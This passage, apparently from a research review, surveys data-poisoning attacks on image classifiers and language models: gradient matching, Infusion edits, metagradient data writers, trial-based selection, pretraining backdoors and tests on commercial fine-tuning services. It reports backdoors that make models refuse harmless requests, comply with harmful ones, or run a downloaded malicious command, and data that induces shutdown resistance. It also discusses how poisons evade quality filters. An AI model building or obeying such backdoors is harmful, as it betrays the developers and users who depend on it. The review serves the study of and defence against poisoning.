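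The attacker, here the dataset's owner, computes the gradient of a surrogate model's loss on the secret response given the secret prompt. As in *Witches' Brew*, the attacker then creates poisons whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The poisons are 64 passages of 256 tokens each, and they need no labels because pretraining consists of predicting each token from the ones before it.

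To optimise the passages, Bouaziz and colleagues used a relaxation called Gumbel-Softmax. At each position the attacker keeps a score $\psi_v$ for every token *v* in the vocabulary and converts the scores to weights:

$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp\big((\psi_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\psi_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

The $g_v$ are random numbers, drawn afresh each time from the Gumbel distribution. With this noise, the token with the largest weight is random, but tokens with higher scores are more likely to be it. The temperature τ controls how far the weights spread. When it is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token and the mixture is close to real text.

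The surrogate receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, so the attacker can follow the gradient back to the scores and adjust them. After the last adjustment, the attacker draws one token for each position, turns the tokens into text and inserts copies of it throughout the dataset.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested the method on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, following the published recipe for SmolLM, a family of small open language models. They trained the surrogates on at least 20 billion tokens. The victims started from different random parameters and trained on 5 or 10 billion tokens, with poisons making up less than 0.005% of the data. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

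The main result is a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest victim model, using four secrets with five-token responses. A model that never trained on the poisons has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of ranking a given random token among its 20 most likely predictions. The test gives a p-value of about that size when 17 of the 20 response tokens rank that high. This is overwhelming evidence that the model trained on the dataset, but it does not mean that the model would write out the response. An attacker who wants a particular output needs the right tokens to rank first, not just among the top 20.

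The complete secret response never appears in the training data, but fragments of it do, judging by the paper's sample poisons, which contain up to three adjacent response tokens. The optimisation may therefore have worked partly by teaching the model which response tokens go together. It did more than that, because random text containing pairs of prompt and response tokens was far less effective, reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁴ at best in a test on the 360-million-parameter model.

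Inserting the whole secret in the training data was more effective than the optimised poisons, and Bouaziz and colleagues treat it as the upper limit for their method. They still prefer the indirect approach, in which gradients helped them keep the secret out of the data, because a company could stop its model from repeating passages of its training data. That would hide a secret inserted directly.

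### Surrogates of a different size

To test whether the attacker needs a surrogate of the victim's size, Bouaziz and colleagues tried every combination of the three models, using four secrets with one-token responses. The table gives the results for a victim with 135 million parameters. A success means that the response token was among the victim's ten most likely predictions. The last column gives the number of successes that produces each p-value in their test.

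| Surrogate | p-value | Successes out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 360 million parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 |

Larger surrogates worked better than one the same size as the victim, which would help an attacker who can download a large open model to attack a smaller closed one. The p-values make the trend look stronger than it is, since each step is only one more success out of four. The three models were also similar. All were Transformers, the standard design for language models, and apart from size they differed mainly in how the largest computes attention.

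The surrogate and the victim do not need the same training documents. When the victim trained on a separate sample from the same collection, the share of response tokens in its top 20 predictions was still 20%, 80% and 100% for the three sizes, from smallest to largest. The shares stayed the same after the victim trained on another billion clean tokens. The identical results in all three conditions suggest that the measure is coarse and might have missed a small drop in the attack's effectiveness.

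Success seems to depend on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the data. Bouaziz and colleagues doubled the dataset twice, from 5 to 20 billion tokens, and halved the share of poison each time. The share of response tokens in the top 20 was 25%, 25% and 20%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern for backdoors written without gradients, where about 250 documents were enough across model sizes. Results also varied between secrets. The 25% came from a 360-million-parameter model, while a model of the same size scored 80% in the other test with the same share of poison.

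These three runs used about 150,000 tokens of poison. A set of 64 passages contains about 16,000 tokens, so each passage would have appeared about nine times. A developer who removed repeated passages could eliminate most of the poison without recognising it.

### The tokeniser

The attacker optimises a sequence of tokens, but the dataset contains text, which the victim's tokeniser must convert back into tokens. If it splits the text differently, the victim trains on a different sequence from the one the attacker optimised. This can happen even with the attacker's own tokeniser, because several token sequences can often produce the same text. Bouaziz and colleagues converted each secret prompt to text and back before using it, to make sure that the conversion would not change it.

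In an earlier version of the paper, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker knows the victim's tokeniser and said that success with a different one was not guaranteed. For the final version, they made poisons with SmolLM's tokeniser and used them to train a 360-million-parameter victim with the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 3 models. On average, 59% of the response tokens were among the victim's top 20 predictions, over two training runs with five secrets. The attack can therefore work when the tokenisers differ, at least when they split mainly English text in similar ways.

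A change of vocabulary affects the dataset's owner more than it would an attacker, because the owner needs p-values and an attacker who wants to change a model's behaviour does not. The p-values rely on response tokens drawn at random from the victim's vocabulary, and text drawn at random from one vocabulary is no longer random in another.

The surrogate's training settings were similar to the victim's in every experiment. Bouaziz and colleagues say that making the poisons required a clean model trained with hyperparameters and infrastructure similar to the victim's. They did not test a surrogate from an unrelated developer, the kind an outsider would most likely have.

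### Filters against optimised text

The poisons in *Winter Soldier* are strings of unrelated words and punctuation, because the method did not require them to read naturally. A publicly available quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that a developer could also remove them with a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the tokens in a text on average.

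Part of the training data in the experiments came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. The researchers added the poisons after that selection, whereas an outsider who posts text on the web has to get it past the classifier first.

Filtering worked less well against the poisoned film reviews. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the training examples by perplexity, the 9% with the highest perplexity contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, since many genuine reviews are also oddly phrased. They found 42 of the 50 by searching for examples that a language model represents similarly to the misclassified sentences, but they had to inspect 1,555 of 6,970 examples. A developer can use that method only after learning what the trigger is.

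Optimised text does not have to look like nonsense. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that fine-tuning text optimised for both gradient similarity and a quality score can survive quality-based selection and affect models other than the one used to create it. Less is known about pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that earlier research had not examined how much poisoned content survives filtering in modern pipelines, and introduces a method for tracing it from web pages into the training data.

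### Editing existing documents

Rosser and colleagues make small changes to documents that are already in the training set instead of adding new ones. Their four-step method, Infusion, uses influence functions to choose the documents and calculate the changes.

1. The attacker defines the behaviour to encourage, such as a high probability of the label "ship" for a photograph of a car, and calculates its gradient at a trained model.
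2. An approximation of the Hessian, computed separately for each layer, gives the influence of every training example on that behaviour. The attacker picks the 100 examples that work most strongly against it.
3. The attacker changes these examples in small steps, using the mixed derivative to decide the direction.
4. Training resumes from a late checkpoint with the altered examples in place of the originals.

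For the image tests, Rosser and colleagues trained a small residual network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and altered 100 of them, about 0.2%. They ran 2,000 experiments, trying each of the ten possible labels as the attacker's target for each of 200 test images. The target label became more probable every time, and the share of cases in which it was the model's top prediction rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because one of the ten labels for each image was the one the model already predicted. In the other 1,800 experiments, the attack changed the prediction to the target label 547 times (30%).

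Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, so the gradients were essential for edits this small. But replacing the same 100 examples with copies of the test image under the attacker's label was more effective than Infusion, though a single copy was less effective. As in *Winter Soldier*, the gradients were useful mainly because they let the attacker avoid including an explicit example of the behaviour.

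The attack transferred weakly between the residual network and a simpler convolutional network. Edits made on the simpler network worked better on the residual network than the other way round. The probability of the attacker's label often rose by 20 to 50 percentage points, but the published comparison shows the best result for each pair of classes, which is higher than an average would be, and there were only three test images per pair.

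### Small effects on language

Rosser and colleagues next trained a Transformer with about 4.8 million parameters to encrypt short texts with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The attacker tried to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt. Editing 100 of the 30,000 training examples usually made the wrong shift somewhat more likely, but in the case they show in detail, the model was still almost as confident in the correct answer as before.

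The attack worked better when the model already had a related tendency. Models that learn this kind of arithmetic often arrange the letters in a circle internally. With a 26-letter alphabet, shifts that shared a factor with 26 were easier to attack. With 29 letters, a prime number, success was lower and more uniform across shifts. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly strengthens behaviour the model has already learned.

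The cipher test added the calculated changes directly to the token embeddings during training and left the training text unchanged. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic. An outside attacker can submit text but cannot alter values inside the victim's model. The setup also makes the weak result more informative. The attacker could move the embeddings to points that match no token and still had little effect, so the difficulty of rounding back to words cannot be the whole explanation.

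In the third test, which used real text, Rosser and colleagues trained a language model with about eight million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of 2.1 million simple children's stories. They tried to make it predict one animal's name where it would normally predict another's. To edit the stories, they gave each position a probability distribution over the vocabulary, adjusted it by gradient ascent and kept the most likely token. This changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories, roughly a tenth of the text, and the edited story they print is visibly garbled.

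The chosen animal's probability rose slightly more than those of the other animals. It exceeded the correct animal's probability in only about 0.1% of the places where the correct name belonged.

These results come from conditions that favour the attacker. In the image and cipher tests, the researchers retrained only the last of ten passes through the data. In the TinyStories test, they repeated the final 1,000 steps of a run of about 300,000 and edited stories from that segment. The victim model therefore shared almost all of its training with the attacker's model, and the effect of the edits had little time to fade. When the researchers repeated more of the image training, the effect generally shrank.

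An outsider lacks the victim's late checkpoint and cannot arrange for a document to appear at the end of training. The main Infusion results are closer to white-box experiments than the term "proxy model" suggests. Only the test across image architectures used a real substitute model. Rosser and colleagues say there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or later training stages.

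### Training a model to write the poison

Attackers can avoid rounding by having another language model write the text. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, used metagradients to train a model that rephrases Wikipedia articles. They gave each rephrased article a weight in the target model's training loss and calculated how a small increase in that weight would affect the chosen outcome. The weight is a continuous number, so this derivative exists even though the words are discrete. They then used the derivative as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trained the rephrasing model to produce more of the articles that promoted the outcome.

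Experiments with deliberately strange goals showed how precise this control can be. In one, training GPT-2 on the rephrased articles changed a block of 441 parameters so that the signs of the changes formed a scannable QR code. In a smaller version with 42 parameters, the generated texts still looked like ordinary rephrasings of Wikipedia, so a filter that removes garbled text would probably not reject them.

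Thrush and colleagues warn that adversaries could use the method for poisoning, but they did not test such an attack. Every text in the target's training set came from their writer, whereas a poisoner controls only a tiny fraction of the training data. The researchers also had the target model's parameters and could train it repeatedly. The QR code took 200 rounds, each with about 98,000 articles.

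The writer learned to produce useful data only when the metagradients included Adam's update rules. Metagradients calculated for plain stochastic gradient descent did not work, even when the target later trained with Adam. *Winter Soldier* did not need this information because gradient matching ignores the optimiser, but its goal was much less exact. An outsider could reasonably guess that a developer uses Adam or something similar.

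### What the surrogate replaced

The table compares the two poisoning methods on the nine items that an exact calculation requires.

| Item | Winter Soldier | Infusion on language |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Replaced by another size of similar model | Victim's own |
| Loss | Same as the victim's | Victim's own |
| Starting parameters | Replaced by a different random start | Victim's own late checkpoint |
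| Other training data | Replaced by a separate sample of the same collection | Victim's own |
| Optimiser and schedule | Similar to the victim's | Victim's own, including its saved state |
| Order of the data | Not needed | Edits limited to examples in the retrained part |
| Tokeniser | Same, except in one test | Victim's own |
| Filtering and deduplication | None after insertion | None after editing |
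| Later training stages | A billion more tokens of similar text | None |

*Winter Soldier* shows that an attacker does not need to know a private run's random starting point or its exact documents and their order, which are the hardest details to obtain. The details it still assumes the attacker knows are easier to guess or look up, since most large language models are Transformers trained to predict the next token, and Bouaziz and colleagues point out that OpenAI has published some of its tokenisers.

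Filtering is harder to approximate with a substitute, because an attacker who does not know a developer's rules cannot tell which poisons will reach the model. Neither method has been tested against the later stages of a commercial developer's training. The extra billion tokens in *Winter Soldier* came from the same collection as the pretraining data, so training on them was a much milder test.

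## Comparisons with attacks that use no gradients

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can write poisons by hand, copy mislabelled examples, or train on many candidate sets and keep whichever works best. Gradient-based attacks are reputed to be stronger than any of these, but the usual argument for this combines two different claims.

One claim is about knowledge. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture, data and parameters can carry out every attack open to someone who knows less, by ignoring the extra information. Write $\mathcal{A}(K)$ for the attacks that are possible with knowledge *K*, and *S*(*a*) for the success of an attack *a*. If *K′* contains everything in *K*, then

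$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(K')} S(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(K)} S(a)$$

This is true by definition, but it compares only the best attack at each level of knowledge. A particular gradient method is one member of $\mathcal{A}(K')$, and a method without gradients may beat it. The claim that gradient methods are the strongest therefore needs experimental evidence.

Attacks with and without gradients both try to get close to the optimum of the same bilevel problem. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes poisoning methods that do not tackle this problem directly as heuristic approaches to it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, describes gradient-based methods as iterative approximations. Using gradients does not guarantee that an attack gets closer to the optimum.

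### A heuristic for linear classifiers

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) matched two gradient-based attacks on linear classifiers with a much simpler method. Gradient-based attacks should do especially well on these classifiers, because implicit differentiation is most accurate there. In the simpler method, the attacker blends several images of one class, adjusts the blend until it lies where images of that class are most common, and labels it as another class. The adjustment uses derivatives of an estimate of the data's density, not of any model's loss. The attacker needs a sample of similar data but not the victim's training set or parameters.

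Cinà and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits (400 training images) and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes (300). It lowered accuracy about as much as the gradient-based attacks did, and more when the penalty on the classifier's parameters was weak. An exact solution to the bilevel problem would do at least as much damage as any other permitted poison on the data the attacker optimised for. The gradient-based attacks had therefore probably stopped at poor solutions, even though they could calculate almost perfectly how training would respond to the poison.

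### Choosing poisons by trial

The most direct comparison for language models comes from Muhamed and colleagues, who fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to carry one of three backdoors. When the trigger appears, the model refuses a harmless request, answers with a destructive computer command, or agrees to a harmful request. Every poisoned example openly pairs the trigger with the attacker's chosen response, so the attacker only decides which prompts to use. Success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the choice of prompts, with the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples held fixed.

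Their method, SAILS, finds good sets by training on some of them and learning to predict the rest.

1. The attacker draws 500 random poison sets, fine-tunes the model on each set together with the clean data, and measures the model's loss on prompts that contain the trigger.
2. A small text model, the scorer, learns to predict that loss from the wording of the poisons.
3. The scorer ranks 500,000 new sets, which takes minutes because it involves no fine-tuning.
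4. The attacker fine-tunes on ten of these sets, eight from the top of the ranking and two chosen at random.
5. The attacker adds the ten results to the scorer's training data, retrains it and returns to step 3. When the budget of fine-tuning runs is gone, the attacker keeps the set with the best measured result.

The scorer learns by gradient descent, as any neural network does, but the attacker never needs a derivative of the victim's loss.

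The researchers compared SAILS with 14 to 19 selectors in each setting, most of them based on gradients. The strongest was a version of TRAK, which compares each candidate's gradient with the gradient of the attacker's loss after compressing both and correcting for curvature. This version also compares the model's activations on the candidates with its activations on triggered prompts, so it needs white-box access. It scores each set by adding its members' scores, and the attacker tests the sets with the highest totals.

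The table shows the success rates when each method had 1,500 fine-tune-and-measure runs.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| Best gradient-based selector | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |

On average, testing the 1,500 sets that the gradient-based selector ranked highest was no better than testing 1,500 random ones. The SAILS figures are slightly inflated because they use the best-performing version of its search in each setting. With the simplest version throughout, the rates were 67%, 88% and 62%. Their average of 72% is still well ahead.

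Gradient scores were more useful when the attacker could run only a few trials. On a much smaller model with 360 million parameters, TRAK reached 36% after ten runs, before SAILS would have had enough data to train a scorer. Random search passed 36% in fewer than 100 runs. SAILS reached 68% after about 370 runs, while TRAK reached only 54% after 1,500. An attacker who trained a text generator by reinforcement learning, with the measured loss as the reward, reached 74% after about 6,500 runs.

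### Why adding up scores fails

Muhamed and colleagues trace the weakness of the gradient-based selectors to two kinds of error. Write $R(S)$ for the success of the poison set *S*, and $R_0$ for the success without any poison. Then

$$R(S) = R_0 + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Each $a_i$ is the separate effect of one example, and each $b_{ij}$ is the interaction between a pair. A negative $b_{ij}$ means that the two examples are partly redundant, and a positive one means that they reinforce each other. A selector may estimate the separate effects badly, which the paper calls precision loss. It also ignores every term after the first sum, which the paper calls additivity loss. Better derivatives reduce precision loss but not additivity loss.

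Suppose poisons A and B are each worth 10 points alone, C and D are each worth 9, and using C and D together adds another 5 points. An attacker who can use two poisons and knows exactly what each is worth alone will choose A and B for 20 points, even though C and D would give 23.

The interactions between poisons were larger than this in the experiments. In the refusal setting, the researchers built a set one poison at a time, testing every addition at each stage. The model's success rate was 0% with two poisons, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four poisons that did best alone reached only 49% together, even though the researchers had measured each one's effect by actual fine-tuning. Four copies of the best poison reached 0%.

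The gradient scores also lost a lot of precision. Across the three settings, the rank correlation between TRAK's scores for single examples and their measured effects was 0.52, 0.23 and −0.17. The correlation was negative in the harmful-compliance setting, where ordinary TRAK and the influence-function selector both scored 0% with ten runs. A random set averaged 28%, so an attacker in that setting would have done better by choosing examples at random.

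Choosing sets with higher scores could make the attack weaker. When the researchers enlarged the pool for the 360-million-parameter model from 900 candidates to 50,000, TRAK found sets with higher scores, but their success rate fell from 36% to 16%. SAILS improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool. A likely reason for TRAK's decline is that a larger pool contains more examples whose scores are too high by chance, and a search for the highest score selects them.

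The researchers also tried to improve the poisons by replacing words in one example whenever this raised its TRAK score. This roughly doubled the score in all three settings. The success rate rose from 38% to 69% in the refusal setting but stayed between 9% and 13% in the other two.

SAILS has a milder form of the same weakness. More aggressive searches for sets that the scorer rated highly sometimes raised predicted success but lowered real success. The method therefore makes its final choice by fine-tuning on the candidates instead of relying on predicted success.

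### How far the result extends

The gradient-based methods in this comparison select poisons from a fixed list. The original attacks use gradients to shape the poisons, which gives the attacker far more freedom. For example, the original Gradient Canceling attack can adjust every pixel, but Muhamed and colleagues adapted it to select from existing texts. This selector averaged 4% in their larger tests, below the 28% of an average random set.

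The paper does not test metagradient descent, which accounts for some interactions between poisons by recalculating the derivative for each one with all the others in place. The results show that adding up gradient scores is a poor way to choose a poison set, but not that SAILS would beat an attack that optimised the same poisons through the whole of fine-tuning.

The datasets were also small. In the main tests, the victim trained on 100 or 200 clean examples and two to five poisons. When the researchers doubled the clean data and kept the same poisons, the success of the SAILS sets fell to 0% under the training procedure used to choose them. With ordinary small batches, some runs on the same data still reached 71%. A poison set that works well for one fine-tuning job may therefore fail when the job changes slightly.

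The main requirement of SAILS is hundreds of trial runs of the victim's fine-tuning. To run them, the attacker needs either the victim's clean data and settings or a service that will run the training, and most outsiders have neither. An attacker with full knowledge of the pipeline could either repeat the training or differentiate the loss, and in these tests would have gained more from repeating the training.

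An attacker may need only an approximate copy of the training job. The researchers trained a scorer on about 1,500 small runs and used it to choose poisons for a larger job with 900 or more clean examples, where they tested only ten sets. Success averaged 69%, compared with 52% for random search with the same total computing power. Transferring poisons to a different model was harder. The researchers inserted sets chosen for Llama 3 into the training data of nine other models and compared the best of ten SAILS sets with the best of ten random ones. The best SAILS set did better on six of the nine models for refusal, six for harmful compliance, and four for the command.

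The computing cost is a smaller obstacle. One of the main tests took about 76 hours on a single high-end processor, and Muhamed and colleagues put the cost of that run at $75 to $150.

### Pretraining attacks with no knowledge of the model

Pretraining is too expensive for an attacker to repeat hundreds of times, so trial-based selection is much less practical there. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, tested an attacker who adds documents to the training data. The attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise, so each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

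The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, two billion, seven billion or 13 billion parameters. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each configuration three times. They trained the larger models on proportionally more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although these made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, or how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. The increase exceeded 200 at the end of training, and an increase of 50 already made the text noticeably worse.

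Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a Llama 3.1 model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. This gives outsiders less reason to optimise their poisons, because if a few hundred plain documents are enough even for a large model, making each one more potent would spare them little work.

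However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a separate test, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands, using three stages of training on clean data: imitation of good answers, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The attacker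 wanted the agent to download and run a remote program when it met a trigger.

The attacker in this study did not know the architecture, tokeniser, clean data, optimiser or any later stage of training. Hu and colleagues assumed only that the poisoned documents entered the pretraining data at random positions. They tested two triggers, a kind of file path that a user's request might naturally contain and a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

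| Parameters | Natural file path | Planted rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The natural trigger worked on file paths that were not in the poisoned documents. The agents never produced the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and their ordinary abilities matched those of unpoisoned models.

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look more reliable than it would be on a single request. A 92.7% success rate by this measure is consistent with an average of about 8% per try. However, an attacker who reaches many users may need only one success.

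These results come from prose that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. In the largest model, documents that imitated a conversation in which an assistant gave the command reached only 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues therefore improved the attack about thirtyfold by changing how they wrote the poisons, without computing any gradients.

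A budget of 0.1% of tokens amounts to roughly half a million documents, since a run with 0.0005% of the tokens poisoned used 2,500. At that smaller budget, the model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger, compared with 20% for a model poisoned at 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The near-constant requirement of 250 documents reported by Souly and colleagues may therefore apply only to simple behaviours that the attacker does not need to preserve through later training.

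### Hidden effects without gradients

The poisoned data in these language-model attacks contains statements or demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. Gradient-based attacks often work under the stricter condition that the data must not reveal the attacker's goal, and one might expect to need gradients for this.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found that gradients of the target model are not necessary. They searched for fine-tuning datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. In one method, which used no gradients of the target model, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, other models judged the resulting data and its effects after fine-tuning, and the search kept and edited the best descriptions. Another method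 rewarded a text generator with the derivatives that Thrush and colleagues had used. Both methods consistently found datasets that looked natural and had effects that were hard to predict.

The methods, two of which rewrite or filter existing data, produced 6,575 datasets covering eight behaviours. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets named a behaviour that the data caused, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also had their effect on all five of the other models tested, which had up to 14 billion.

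Ye and colleagues gave their methods different amounts of computing power and tuning, and deliberately did not attempt a fair comparison. Each of their datasets, about 150 examples, was also all of the fine-tuning data, whereas a poisoner usually controls a small share. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when they repeated the fine-tuning. The study establishes that an attacker can find hidden effects without gradients, but not that this works as well as using gradients.

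### Which attack is strongest for which goal

Fendley and colleagues list six measures for comparing attacks: success rate, performance on clean inputs, efficiency (how much the attacker achieves with a given amount of poison), persistence through further training, stealth, and whether the labels stay correct. An attack can be strong on one measure and weak on another, and ranking attacks by success rate alone favours attackers who accept the fewest restrictions.

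Simple attacks are hard to beat when there are no restrictions on the data. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), a plain backdoor that marks images with a fixed patch succeeded almost 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Three defences reduced its success rate to between 0.2% and 26%, so the simple attack is strong but easier to remove. Openly mislabelled copies also worked better than an equal number of Rosser and colleagues' gradient-based edits, and an openly inserted secret worked better than the optimised poisons of *Winter Soldier*.

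A plain backdoor works only when its trigger appears, so it does not help an attacker who wants one unaltered photograph misclassified or wants the model to make more mistakes in general. For those goals, gradient-based attacks have the best results on deep networks, particularly when the poisons must keep correct labels and look natural. But the image experiments mostly compared gradient methods with each other or with random changes. A trial-based search with as many runs as SAILS had might narrow the gap.

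Gradient-based attacks are therefore the strongest known attacks for some restricted goals, but not for poisoning in general. These restrictions matter to an attacker who expects the developer to inspect the data. The highest success rates for backdoors in language models come from attacks that used no gradients, and those carried out in pretraining required no knowledge of the model.

The table lists the main results by goal. The success rates are not comparable between rows because each study defined success differently.

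| Goal and method | Uses gradients of a model's loss | Knowledge needed | Poison budget | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify any image with a patch: plain backdoor, *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* | No | None of the model | 0.5% of CIFAR-10 | Almost 100%, without defences |
| Backdoor through fine-tuning: SAILS, Muhamed and colleagues | No | Clean data and settings, or a way to run the victim's training | 2 to 5 examples beside 100 to 200 clean ones | 77% average |
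| Same backdoors: TRAK with activations, Muhamed and colleagues | Yes | The same, plus parameters and activations | Same | 56% average |
| Gibberish after a trigger: plain documents, Souly and colleagues | No | None of the model | 250 documents | Worked at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Malicious command from an agent: plain documents, Hu and colleagues | No | None of the model | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | 92.7% or 10.5% in 32 tries, depending on the trigger |
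| Ordinary-looking data with a hidden effect: evolutionary search, Ye and colleagues | No | A small model to fine-tune repeatedly | All of the fine-tuning data, about 150 examples | Effects for all eight behaviours, often modest |
| Hidden secret response: gradient matching, *Winter Soldier* | Yes | A similar surrogate and similar data | Less than 0.005% of tokens | About 17 of 20 response tokens among the model's 20 likeliest |
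| Misclassify one unaltered image, with correct labels: gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues | Yes | The architecture, or a similar surrogate | 0.05% of ImageNet | 80% |
| Lower overall accuracy: metagradient descent, Engstrom and colleagues | Yes | Clean data and the learning algorithm | 2.5% of CIFAR-10 | Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78% |

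## Tests on training services whose internals the attacker cannot see

Researchers who study poisoning usually train the victim's model themselves and withhold some of its details from the simulated attacker. Commercial training services allow a more realistic test because the provider trains a model on a customer's data and lets the customer use it without seeing how it was made. Several groups have uploaded poisoned data to such services, but the only known tests with gradient-based poisons date from 2020 and involve images.

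### Google Cloud AutoML

Huang and colleagues tested their MetaPoison attack on Google Cloud AutoML, which trains image classifiers for customers who do not want to design their own. The customer chooses how long to train and how fast the finished model must run. Google keeps the architecture and all other training details private.

The researchers poisoned dog photographs in CIFAR-10, using a small residual network as the surrogate, and then uploaded the dataset to the service. They wanted the service's model to classify a particular photograph of a bird as a dog, and they trained two models for each of ten birds. With a poison budget of 0.5%, or 250 images, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time, which is probably about four of the 20 models. It hardly changed the models' accuracy on other images.

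When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of residual network themselves, the attack succeeded 72% of the time with a budget of 1%. The hidden pipeline may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests used different budgets and success on the researchers' own models fell most steeply between 1% and 0.1%.

Geiping and colleagues tried gradient matching on the same service with ImageNet, using a publicly available ResNet-18 as the surrogate. They wanted a photograph of an otter to be classified as a Labrador retriever. They trained the service's model five times on the poisoned data. "Labrador retriever" was among the five most likely labels every time, but it came first only once. In their other experiments, they count only first place as a success. By that measure, the success rate here would be 20%, compared with 80% in their main ImageNet test.

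The attack on the service did worse even though the attacker had more freedom. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness levels instead of eight, and Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that the service required larger changes. The attacker could also poison twice the share of the dataset, 0.1%. The service accepted at most a million images, so the researchers uploaded no more than 950 from each class. At that size, 0.1% of the dataset covered nearly every Labrador photograph in the training set.

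The test covered a single target, and the published account gives no results for clean models trained on the service. A clean model might also rank "Labrador" fairly high for an otter photograph, so the top-five result is weaker evidence than the one first-place result.

In both AutoML tests, the researchers uploaded the whole dataset, not just the poisons, so they knew the clean data exactly. Their surrogates had trained on the same collection of images, and they made sure that every poison reached the service with the right label. But they made the poisons without any feedback from the service. An outsider with a good surrogate could have made the same poisons, but would still have had to get them into the victim's dataset.

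### Backdoors in a closed language model

Some providers also fine-tune their language models on customers' data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* includes a test of the harmful-request backdoor on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model whose parameters are private. The researchers mixed ordinary instructions with equal numbers of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model should refuse, and harmful requests with the trigger, which it should answer.

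Souly and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data and repeated each combination five times. As with the open Llama model, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern for a backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) also used GPT-3.5-turbo, with 5 to 250 poisons in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The researchers set the learning rate for two Llama models but used OpenAI's default schedule for GPT-3.5-turbo. Hidden settings like this do not hinder an attacker who writes poisons by hand.

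The GPT-3.5-turbo experiments used a model that its provider actually keeps private. They show that plain backdoor data can work in that setting, but they did not test gradient-based poisons, so they cannot show whether optimisation would have helped. The model was also several generations old by 2025.

### Choosing poisons through an API

Muhamed and colleagues tested SAILS, their method of choosing poisons by trial, on Kimi K2.5, a much larger and newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time. The researchers fine-tuned it through Tinker, a training service run by Thinking Machines. They used the backdoor that makes a model refuse harmless requests, and each training set contained 200 clean examples and two poisons.

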